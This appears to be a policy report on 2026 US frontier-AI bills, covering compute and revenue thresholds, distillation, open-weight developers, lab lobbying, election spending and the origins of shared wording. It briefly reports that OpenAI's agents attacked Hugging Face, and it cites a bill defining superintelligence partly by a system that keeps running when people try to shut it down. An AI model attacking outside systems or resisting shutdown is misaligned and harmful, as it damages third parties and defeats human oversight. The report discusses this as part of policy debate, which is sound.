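Both the chip's speed and its hourly price are uncertain. If a newer chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second and cost $3 an hour, the same run would cost about $83 million. The Kill Switch Act's $100 million would buy about 7 × 10^25 operations on the older chip and about 1.2 × 10^26 on the newer one, so its cost test is fairly close to the compute test in the other bills.

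These figures cover only the final run. A developer also pays for staff, data, failed experiments and later training to improve the model's reasoning. The FRONTIER Act counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so Harrow would have to add it to the result of the formula. The July text gives the threshold as "10✖26", which taken literally is 260 operations. This appears to be a misprint, which Congress would presumably correct.

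### The case for a compute threshold and the case against

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny. More compute has generally produced more capable models. A developer knows before training how much compute a model will use, and an outsider can check the figure against the company's computing bills and records. Because large training runs are expensive, a university or small company is unlikely to exceed a threshold by accident.

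But Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get more scrutiny, and tests of its capabilities would then determine which safeguards it needed. The FRONTIER Act follows this advice only in part, because how closely auditors will examine a company above the threshold depends on its revenue and spending, not on test results.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that compute tracks danger well enough to serve as a threshold. She argues that the relationship between the two is uncertain and changes quickly, and that smaller models have repeatedly overtaken larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model more than twenty times its size. Llama trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, but training compute is roughly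 proportional to model size multiplied by tokens, so Llama used only about a fifth as much compute as Falcon.

Specialised models that need far less compute can also be dangerous. Unlike President Biden's 2023 order, the FRONTIER Act has no lower threshold for biological models, and it covers only models that learn from broad data and can do many kinds of task. A company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model solely to design viral proteins would still have no obligations under the Act.

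Hooker's examples are strong evidence against treating compute as a measure of danger, but weaker evidence against using it to decide whom to question first. A compute threshold can miss some dangerous models and still save officials from examining thousands of harmless ones. The bigger problem for legislators is that it misses more dangerous models as time passes.

### Why a fixed line loses its meaning

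Since 2024, developers have relied more on computing that a model uses after training. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, using about two operations per active parameter for each token. An answer from Harrow's model takes 10^15 operations if the model writes 1,000 tokens and 10^18 if it writes a million. The longer answer may be much better, but neither adds to the training total that determines whether the law applies.

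A developer can also pass capability from a large model to a small one through distillation, or training the small model on the large one's answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, most of them generated with its R1 model, to improve smaller models made by Alibaba and Meta. The FRONTIER Act would count the compute used to train and then modify the smaller model, but its definition doesn't mention the compute used to train the larger model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

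Better training methods affect the threshold most over several years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a little less than a threefold improvement each year. The estimate has wide error bars and the pace may have changed since, so the following figures assume a threefold improvement each year.

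If training Harrow's model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 2026, matching it would take 4 × 10^25 in 2027, 1.3 × 10^25 in 2028 and 4.4 × 10^24 in 2029. With the same chips and rental price, the cost would fall from $167 million to about $6 million by 2029. A start-up worth $20 million could then just about afford to train a model as capable as the one that brought Harrow under federal supervision three years earlier, without reaching the compute threshold. Harrow could train an equally capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations after waiting only about two months.

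The largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are far behind the best. Suppose the largest run of 2026 uses 10^27 operations and the record grows fourfold each year, roughly the historical rate. A threshold of 10^26 operations would be a tenth of the record in 2026 but less than a hundredth in 2028. Companies well behind the leaders would then have to report on models no longer considered advanced.

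Because of these two trends, the government would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models with a given dangerous capability, but raise it to cover only the leading companies. The FRONTIER Act allows only increases. The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) confirms, and would have to review them at least every two years. The Under Secretary must consider efficiency gains when setting the thresholds, but could not lower one in response.

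A rule that lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it prevents them from regulating small companies without asking Congress. It also means that Congress would have to pass another law once small models became dangerous. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which relies on compute alone, would similarly require a joint resolution of Congress to adopt a new definition. Altman's 2023 proposal was more flexible than the present bills because it would have let the government move the threshold either way. If Congress were worried about giving officials that much discretion, it could let them lower the threshold only after a public finding that smaller models could cause a catastrophe.

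### How many models would cross the line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models fixed thresholds would cover. It estimates that by the end of 2028 there will be between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 operations, and between 103 and 306 above 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Both are 90 per cent ranges for cumulative totals, and the paper forecasts that each year will add more models than the last.

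Outsiders can check this forecast only roughly, because the leading labs rarely publish training compute. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by June 2025, but a similar count for 10^26 in 2026 would rely heavily on guesses about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The lower end of the forecast looks reachable, since five labs each training three new models above 10^26 every year from 2026 to 2028 would produce 45. In June 2026 alone, Anthropic had two advanced models on the market and OpenAI launched another, although versions of one underlying model may not count separately. Current evidence isn't enough to confirm the upper end.

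Five labs could account for all 148 models if each had trained about 30, so the thresholds could cover many models but few companies. The forecast matters most for a law like the MONITOR Act, which would require official approval for each model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company with a second frontier model would have to file another report but would not have to register again or undergo a second yearly audit.

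Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that a law covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That number is steady enough for an agency to plan its staffing. But whether the law covered Harrow's models could depend on how much compute Thorne, its closest rival, had used, and Thorne might keep that secret. The government could give companies certainty by publishing the threshold each January, but it would first have to make developers report their compute.

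### Regulating the company or the capability

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argue that a law should cover developers based on characteristics of the company rather than of its models. The trigger could be yearly spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion. They reason that much of the danger comes from a developer's activities as a whole, including its research, its security and its use of unreleased models.

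A rule based on the company avoids several of the problems with compute thresholds. If Harrow spent $2 billion a year, it would be covered whether the money went to one enormous model, a hundred distilled ones or reasoning at run time. It could not avoid coverage by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. The government would also know which companies to supervise before any of them had built something dangerous. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI in July regardless of how much compute had gone into the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack.

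A spending test can also cover the wrong companies, such as a carmaker that spends $1 billion a year on self-driving software but trains no general-purpose model. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this by counting spending only if the company has also trained a frontier model. Its spending test is hard to evade through accounting, since it counts money whether the company expenses it immediately or spreads it over several years. But a company must still meet a fixed compute threshold first, so the Act keeps the weaknesses of such a threshold.

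Regulating the company also does not solve the problem of capable models becoming cheap to build. If a $20 million start-up can match Harrow's 2026 model in 2029, its spending will be far below any plausible threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best while the most dangerous work costs billions of dollars. Once it no longer does, Congress will have to choose between regulating many small companies and relying on something else, such as liability or better defences against attacks.

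Some legislators would define coverage by what a model can do. Warner's Secure AI Act does this and would also cover systems that combine several models, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. Senator Cantwell's framework, released on 7 October, proposes federal standards for AI capable of causing catastrophic harm, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence partly by whether a system can speed up AI research, break into secured systems or keep running when a person tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring.

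A capability test would cover a small dangerous model and exempt a large harmless one, which is what most people want from a threshold. It is more accurate than a compute threshold but gives a start-up much less warning, because the company could not find out whether the law applied until it had paid to train the model. If the tests needed classified information about pathogens or cyberattacks, the start-up would also need the government's help. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring tests only above a fairly low compute line, perhaps 10^25 operations, and then imposing the heavier duties only on models that proved dangerous.

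### What the tests mean for open-weight developers

A compute threshold applies equally to models that anyone can download and models that developers keep on their own servers. A revenue threshold is less likely to cover developers who give their models away, unless they make money from something else. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, Meta's advertising revenue would put it in the "large" tier even if its models earned nothing. Under the Kill Switch Act, only revenue from the system would count, so a popular free model might never be covered. That gap is hard to justify on safety grounds, but the bill's main requirement would suit an open model badly anyway, because its developer cannot shut down a copy running on someone else's computer.

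The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification. If Harrow sold access to a model in October and published its weights the following March, it would have to publish a second report that included any tests it had done for catastrophic risk. This requirement seems reasonable, since anyone who downloaded the weights could remove the model's safeguards, and it would not prevent the release.

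The Act's definition of a frontier model could create a larger problem for companies that build on other developers' weights. It counts the compute of the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose Wick, the imaginary newcomer, downloads Harrow's model and fine-tunes it on one billion tokens of legal documents. The fine-tuning takes 3 × 10^21 operations by the formula, or about $4,200 of computing on the assumptions used earlier. But the finished model's total, including Harrow's original training, is just over 1.2 × 10^26 operations. On one reading, Wick has trained a frontier model and must publish a report before deploying it.

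The other reading is that Wick is not a frontier developer, because it did not itself use 10^26 operations. This is probably closer to what the sponsors want, since they promised to leave start-ups alone. It would also be sensible, because Harrow would already have reported on the model and Wick's change cost about one forty-thousandth as much as the original training. But the text is unclear, and a small company might not want to risk a fine of up to $1 million a day on its lawyer's interpretation.

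The European Commission addressed the same question in guidelines published in July 2025. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Harrow's model, that threshold would be 4 × 10^25 operations, or about $56 million of computing. A similar clause in the FRONTIER Act would protect nearly every start-up that uses open models. Congress might still want to exclude from that clause anyone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards, which can take very little compute.

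Any of these tests would be harder to enforce against open-weight developers abroad. The FRONTIER Act covers companies operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so it could apply to a Chinese developer that offered a large enough model to Americans, but collecting a fine from that developer or inspecting its computers would be difficult. American open-weight developers could then face duties that a Chinese competitor ignored, but only if they trained models above the compute threshold. The Allen Institute could have used more than eighty times as much compute for its 2025 model without reaching that threshold.

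### A start-up about to cross the line

A large training run costs $140 million, so Wick would stay below the compute threshold if it had only $20 million. If it had instead raised $1.5 billion to compete with Harrow, it would become a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act as soon as it began a run that would exceed 10^26 operations, because the definition includes companies that have "initiated the training" of such a model. But most of its duties would not begin until it released the model or had a serious incident.

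Wick would reach the next tier more gradually. If it spent $30 million a month on AI development, its total would pass $1 billion in the thirty-fourth month. If it had also earned more than $50 million over the preceding three years, it would become a "large" developer on the first day of the next month. Once the Act was fully in force, Wick would have 90 days to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register. It could predict this change a year or more ahead. Because only the previous 36 months count, Wick could also leave the tier if it later cut its spending.

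SB 53 uses the calendar year instead. If Wick's revenue for 2027 passed $500 million in June, Wick would not join California's "large" tier until January 2028. Joining that tier would take a company from the lighter duties to all those that Google has, even if its revenue were only just above the line. Tech Times lists Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind in the similar tier of the Great American AI Act draft. None of them is small, but a fast-growing challenger could join them within a year or two of its first successful product.

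Any sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Wick could stop its training run early, delay some spending until an older month dropped out of the 36-month total, or build on an open model. Selling itself to Thorne would not help, because Thorne is already covered. Wick's investors would probably not let it give up a promising model to avoid publishing a report. They might hesitate to let it reach the "large" tier if the duties there were expensive, but a company that reached that tier would already have spent $1 billion on AI.

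## How far the frontier labs shaped the drafts

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave several congressional offices a draft bill with the same $1 billion and 50-person definition of catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act. The company's June framework also has the same $500 million revenue threshold as the Great American AI Act draft. These overlaps are weak evidence that the labs are writing the rules, because the definition's figures and the revenue threshold were already in California law, and the definition grew out of state bills that most of the labs opposed. The labs' influence is easier to see in what legislators took out of those bills.

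### Access, influence and capture

A company has access if officials meet its staff and read its papers. It has influence if something it did changes a bill or a vote. Capture also requires that the change benefit the industry and harm the public.

Suppose a bill gives AI companies 24 hours to report a serious incident. An imaginary developer, Harrow, meets the bill's sponsor in March and asks for 72 hours, and in April the sponsor changes the deadline to 72. The sponsor's diary would show that Harrow had access to her. Proving influence would also require knowing whether hospitals and security firms had asked for the same change, or why the sponsor says she made it. Even if Harrow did influence her, it would not have captured her if early reports are so unreliable that the longer deadline is better for everyone.

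Access is the easiest of the three to prove. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Altman met congressional leaders in early June, the same week that OpenAI published its blueprint and the House sponsors released their draft. A photograph reprinted by Lau and colleagues shows him leaving a meeting with Senator Cruz on 29 July. By September Cruz was negotiating the Senate's catastrophic-risk bill. Neither meeting is evidence of what Altman asked for or whether he got it.

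### What the companies spent on lobbying

Federal law requires companies to report each quarter how much they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise. The 2025 figures below come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, a group that campaigns for limits on money in politics. Anthropic's 2025 figure is the exception and comes from Quartz (2026). The 2026 figures combine the Tech Oversight Project's first-quarter list with second-quarter totals from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

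| Company | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | about $13.1 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | $9.4 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | about $5.6 million |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | about $2.6 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | about $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $2.2 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI together spent less than a quarter as much as Meta on lobbying in 2025, but their spending has grown quickly. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $2.11 million in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI spent $1.53 million that quarter, and Nvidia spent $2.15 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that all three set records. Comparisons with Nvidia are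 rough because it uses a tax-law definition of lobbying and the two labs do not. Infobae puts Nvidia's 2025 total at about $6 million, a million more than Issue One does.

The six companies in the table paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. Not all of them were working on frontier models, since Meta and Google also lobby on children's safety and copyright. Anthropic lobbied on military procurement, among other subjects, early in the year because it was in a dispute with the Pentagon, and by the second quarter it was also lobbying on AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that OpenAI's lobbying in the third quarter included safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies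 that share information.

The filings don't break down spending by subject. They also don't show which side a company took on each clause, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, so a company that lists "AI safety" might want a stricter bill or no bill at all. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thinks the lobbying has been "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support for the industry. That is plausible, but the spending figures alone can't confirm it.

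Heavy spending also doesn't reliably bring success. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 federal policy issues and found only a weak link between a side's resources and whether it got its way. Most attempts to change policy failed, which helped whoever preferred the existing rules. On frontier AI, that favours companies and investors who want no new federal duties over those trying to pass a particular bill.

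### Election money

Election spending has been much larger. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-linked political groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums.

The largest network, Leading the Future, supports candidates who want a single national approach to AI and lighter regulation. *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) traces $100 million of its funding to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. OpenAI says it is independent of the group, although OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to *So Much For 'Leading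 The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation).

Public First Action, which wants stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. But Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic barred the group from using the first $20 million it gave to influence federal elections. The group's allied super PACs also received at least $5.5 million from other donors, whom the group has not named, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards.

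Meta set aside $65 million for state contests and later took back $25 million, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

The clearest case of spending against a bill's author is the campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost a congressional primary in June, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project thinks the group wanted to frighten other legislators away from AI safety. If it succeeded, there would be little evidence, because a legislator who decides not to write a bill leaves no text to compare.

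The same network supported Representative Obernolte before his primary on 2 June, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Two days after the vote, he and Trahan released the Great American AI Act draft, with its three-year limit on state laws. Obernolte had led the House's bipartisan task force on AI in 2024 and was already one of the chamber's best-known voices on AI, so the donors may well have supported him because they liked his views, although the sequence looks suspicious. The $750,000 that the network announced was also shared among his race and other House primaries in California and Washington state.

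Most of Leading the Future's candidates in close races lost in November, though many in safer races won. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely withdrew from direct support for candidates in the general election. The side that favours lighter rules had more money, but Public First Action's $80 million was on the other side, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was wrong to claim before the vote that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

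### Where the shared wording came from

Senator Scott Wiener of California introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered, among others, models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same computing threshold as in President Biden's October 2023 executive order. It defined a critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused, for example, by a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but later proposals kept much of this structure with different numbers.

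| Text | Harm that counts | Line for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million | $100 million to train a model |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | 100 people or $1 billion | $100 million of computing for frontier models |
| SB 53, California, September 2025 | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | $500 million revenue |
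| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | $500 million revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | $1 billion of AI spending and $50 million revenue over 36 months |
| Anthropic's draft and framework, 2026 | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion on AI research |

The $1 billion figure was in the bill that New York's legislature passed three months before SB 53 became law, and California law combined it with 50 people before any of the federal texts did. These dates support Anthony Cimino of Anthropic, who says in a statement reprinted by Mowshowitz that the threshold in his company's draft came directly from California law.

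The federal definition also copies California's smaller details. Both definitions cover models that would "materially contribute" to harm from a single incident, and both exclude lawful federal activity and information that is already public. Drafters working independently would be unlikely to choose all of these details. But copying an enacted statute is common in legislation, and the House sponsors said openly that they wanted to turn the leading state rules into national ones.

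Advocacy groups were closer to the original drafting than the labs were. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action officially sponsored SB 1047, and the last two also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. Some safety groups share donors with Anthropic, but the groups behind SB 1047 supported a stronger bill than Anthropic wanted, and Nathan Calvin of Encode has been one of the harshest critics of Anthropic's federal draft. These disagreements make it less likely that a common donor controls both sides.

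The revenue threshold has a more mixed origin. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed transparency rules for developers above a certain size, and suggested revenue of about $100 million or spending of about $1 billion a year on research or capital as possible cutoffs. Two months later California adopted a revenue threshold of $500 million for its heavier duties. Anthropic may have helped to popularise the idea of exempting companies by revenue, but similar ideas were already circulating in June, when an expert group convened by Newsom discussed thresholds based on a developer's size and Ball and Ramakrishnan published their case for regulating companies by research spending. By 2026 Anthropic had followed California in replacing its own $100 million figure with $500 million.

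California's higher revenue threshold is also relevant to the charge of protecting incumbents. A developer earning $300 million a year would have been above the threshold Anthropic suggested but is below California's. The change spared more of Anthropic's potential challengers, along with any large lab whose revenue was still small.

#### Two clauses with less certain origins

The American AI Security Act of November would let a developer release its model if the NSA missed the deadline for reviewing it. OpenAI's June blueprint also proposed a review before release with the same rule, so the company may have influenced the bill. But the rule could also have come from merger law. Since the 1970s, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, after which they can go ahead if officials don't act. The bill also differs from OpenAI's plan by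 generally requiring developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations, which the company presumably did not want.

A lab is more likely to have influenced the FRONTIER Act's limit on other officials' power to halt a model. The June House draft contained no power to halt a model. Later that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The July text gave the Secretary of Commerce a halt power and barred other officials from restricting a model on the same grounds. Anthropic had an obvious reason to want that protection. Its own draft would also stop any other agency from suspending a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Cimino says the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers alone.

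A motive and convenient timing don't show who proposed the July clause. Five Democratic senators had their own complaints about how the administration treated Anthropic, and any drafter might want one clear procedure instead of several improvised ones. An email from a lab to the sponsors, or a statement from the sponsors about where the language came from, would be much stronger evidence.

### The draft that Anthropic handed to Congress

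Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been showing legislators its draft. Cimino said policymakers had asked to see the company's framework written as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few offices already working on the subject.

A finished draft helps a congressional office that has few staff and many subjects to cover. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by giving them information and labour. A lab can therefore affect a law without changing anybody's mind. If a lab supplies 40 clauses and the office has time to rewrite only ten, the lab's choices survive in the other 30.

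Experts who compared Anthropic's text with the FRONTIER Act found it stronger in some respects and weaker in others. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought it had better rules on auditors' access to information and on continuous auditing. But he found its rule-making powers "almost nonexistent" and its emergency powers weaker, in comments that Mowshowitz collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft would require evaluators to register but not to obtain a licence. Bullock warned that they would then compete to offer labs the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

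The halt power would be hard to use. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a catastrophe was imminent and, by Calvin's reading, that nothing short of a halt would prevent it. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could issue the first order without going to court. Bullock noted that Anthropic's choice to require a judge's approval had a respectable reason, since a president who disliked a company could abuse an emergency power. Anthropic had just spent 18 days under export controls. The requirement could therefore protect both Anthropic's business and the rule of law.

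The clause on state laws is harder to defend. In June Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to CNA. Bores said the company had also written in its framework that Congress should override state law only with rules at least as strong as those the framework proposed. He argued that the draft fell short of that standard and was in places weaker than existing state law. Calvin thought the draft might even stop state courts from halting a dangerous model. Cimino replied that the company would revise the wording so that states could still help set standards for evaluators and ensure that a lab can shut down its models.

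Anthropic tried to influence Congress, but the bills that followed within weeks departed from its draft. SAFE would use government evaluators, and both SAFE and MONITOR would let officials block a model without first asking a judge. Anthropic's draft could still affect bills in 2027, especially if negotiators want a compromise between FRONTIER and these stricter proposals.

### Comments on the June draft

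The bill's sponsors heard from many people besides the labs. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the June draft. ArcaMax reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws, and that Steinhauser's group praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but rejected its preemption clause.

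Brad Carson leads both Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public First Action, so the head of a group that has received $40 million from Anthropic was attacking a kind of clause that Anthropic later put in its own bill. Despite the funding, he and the company disagreed on one of the subjects it cares about most.

The July text made some concessions to several sides. Safety groups got a halt power and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Companies kept a federal limit on state frontier rules, now with a narrower scope but no expiry date. The bill dropped whistleblower protection, but this was not clearly a favour to the labs, since Anthropic's own draft includes it. Without the sponsors' correspondence, it is hard to match each change to the group that asked for it.

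### The policy window

On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, published an essay titled "The AI Policy Window Is Open. We Need to Act." He called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four pending California bills. The newsletter Malone News quotes his closing promise about the window, "We intend to use it," and treats the essay as part of a campaign for regulatory capture.

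The political scientist John Kingdon argued that people who want a policy often prepare it long in advance and wait for a crisis or an election that makes it possible. Malone News applies this idea to September. The Sanders-Casar bill came out before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Lehane's essay followed on the 9th, and Amodei's essay on pacing on the 12th. Altman and Musk backed Amodei within hours, and the newsletter thinks they must have had advance notice.

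Some of this was coordinated. The newsletter cites press reports that Coxon and a colleague who stayed at Anthropic timed their statements together. Its only evidence that the chief executives coordinated is how quickly they replied, and people who follow X closely can agree with an essay quickly without planning to. Lehane was also using an opportunity that already existed. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and legislators would have been discussing AI rules that September whatever he wrote.

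The essay is better evidence of a change in OpenAI's position. Birnbaum reported in February, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied aggressively against state safety rules. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) contrasted that lobbying with Altman's early support for broad regulation. The company may have changed its mind after the July attack, or it may have decided that rules were coming and it should help choose them. Its lobbying on the four California bills would be a good test of which explanation is right, since a company can endorse a bill and still have its lobbyists ask for the important clauses to be removed.

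### Lighter rules and heavier rules for rivals

Companies can gain from lighter rules for everyone or from heavier rules for their competitors. The best-documented cases of influence involve lighter rules for everyone.

In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. Billy Perrigo obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and described it in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). Google and Microsoft had lobbied for a similar result. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, although it gave their developers other duties. This matched OpenAI's request, but several companies had made the same case, so no one can say how much OpenAI influenced the outcome.

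Newer companies also wanted lighter rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for developers of foundation models, after lobbying by European AI start-ups, including France's Mistral. Labs that were trying to catch up evidently thought strict rules would burden them too, not only the leaders. The EU's final AI Act kept binding duties.

SB 1047 provides the clearest proof that a lab changed a bill, because both versions of the text, the lab's request and the sponsor's explanation are public. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted the bill to drop a proposed new agency and most of the state's power to punish developers before any harm occurred. In August Wiener, the bill's sponsor, removed the agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm, and said he had accepted several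 of Anthropic's amendments. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

It is less clear whether this was capture. Wiener made the changes partly to save the bill, and a weaker law might have been better for Californians than none. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed even the amended version, and OpenAI argued that such rules belonged in federal law. Newsom vetoed it that September. He gave his own reasons, including that the bill covered models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, so the veto wasn't due only to the opposing letters.

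New York also softened its RAISE Act before it became law. The legislature had set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign in December 2025 cut these to $1 million and $3 million and followed California's law more closely. Technology companies had lobbied for changes, but Trump had also just ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave Hochul another reason to want a law like the one California already had.

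Most of the evidence that labs sought heavier rules for rivals concerns China. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to consider restrictions on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. In the same submission, it asked for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic supports tight controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which would slow Chinese rivals and cost Nvidia sales. There may be good security reasons for both positions, but OpenAI and Anthropic would also gain commercially.

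The record mostly contradicts the charge that the proposals would protect incumbents from American start-ups, because the revenue and spending thresholds exempt nearly all of these start-ups until they grow large.

Companies and investors that oppose any new duties also have influence. Andreessen's firm first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent $120,000 in one quarter that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). It is now a main funder of Leading the Future, and Andreessen sits on a White House advisory council with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

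### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how industry influences policymaking in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping what policymakers discuss and how they frame it. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over information. Seven mentioned influence through the industry's prestige, and seven mentioned influence through the media.

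Most of these channels do not appear in lobbying disclosures. If officials learn about AI mainly from researchers the labs fund, they may share the labs' view before any lobbyist contacts them. But the study records what experts believed, and the 17 people the researchers selected cannot represent everyone who works on AI policy. A channel that 15 of them mentioned is not necessarily more powerful than one that seven mentioned, since lobbying and agenda-setting are easier to notice than prestige. The interviews also took place before the federal bills of 2026.

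Later studies draw on more documents but are often by groups that campaign on the subject. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in 2025 that leading developers had better access than civil society groups to the people drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, including separate workshops. Their report is good evidence of unequal access. The Campaign Legal Center traced spending in the 2026 elections and found a strategy copied from the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily to elect friendly legislators. Neither study isolates the effect of that access or spending on particular clauses.

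A stronger study would collect each company's written requests, compare successive versions of the same bill, and check who else had asked for each change. It would also have to include failed requests, because counting only the successes would exaggerate any lobbyist's influence.

### What the labs did not get

The labs failed to get much of what they asked for. Some of the requests in the table below came after the bill in the second column, so they show where a lab and the legislators disagreed, but not necessarily that the legislators considered the request and refused it.

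| What companies wanted | What happened or what the bills say |
|---|---|
| A ten-year bar on state AI laws (Microsoft and Meta, 2025) | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, and a second attempt failed that autumn |
| Federal rules that displace state frontier laws (OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026) | The July FRONTIER Act would do this, but Trahan's November revision would keep stronger state laws |
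| A government tester with no power to block a release (OpenAI, June 2026) | MONITOR and SAFE would both let the government block one |
| A halt only by order of a federal judge (Anthropic, autumn 2026) | FRONTIER and SAFE would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce |
| Registered evaluators that need no licence (Anthropic, autumn 2026) | FRONTIER would license the auditors of the largest developers, and SAFE would use government evaluators |

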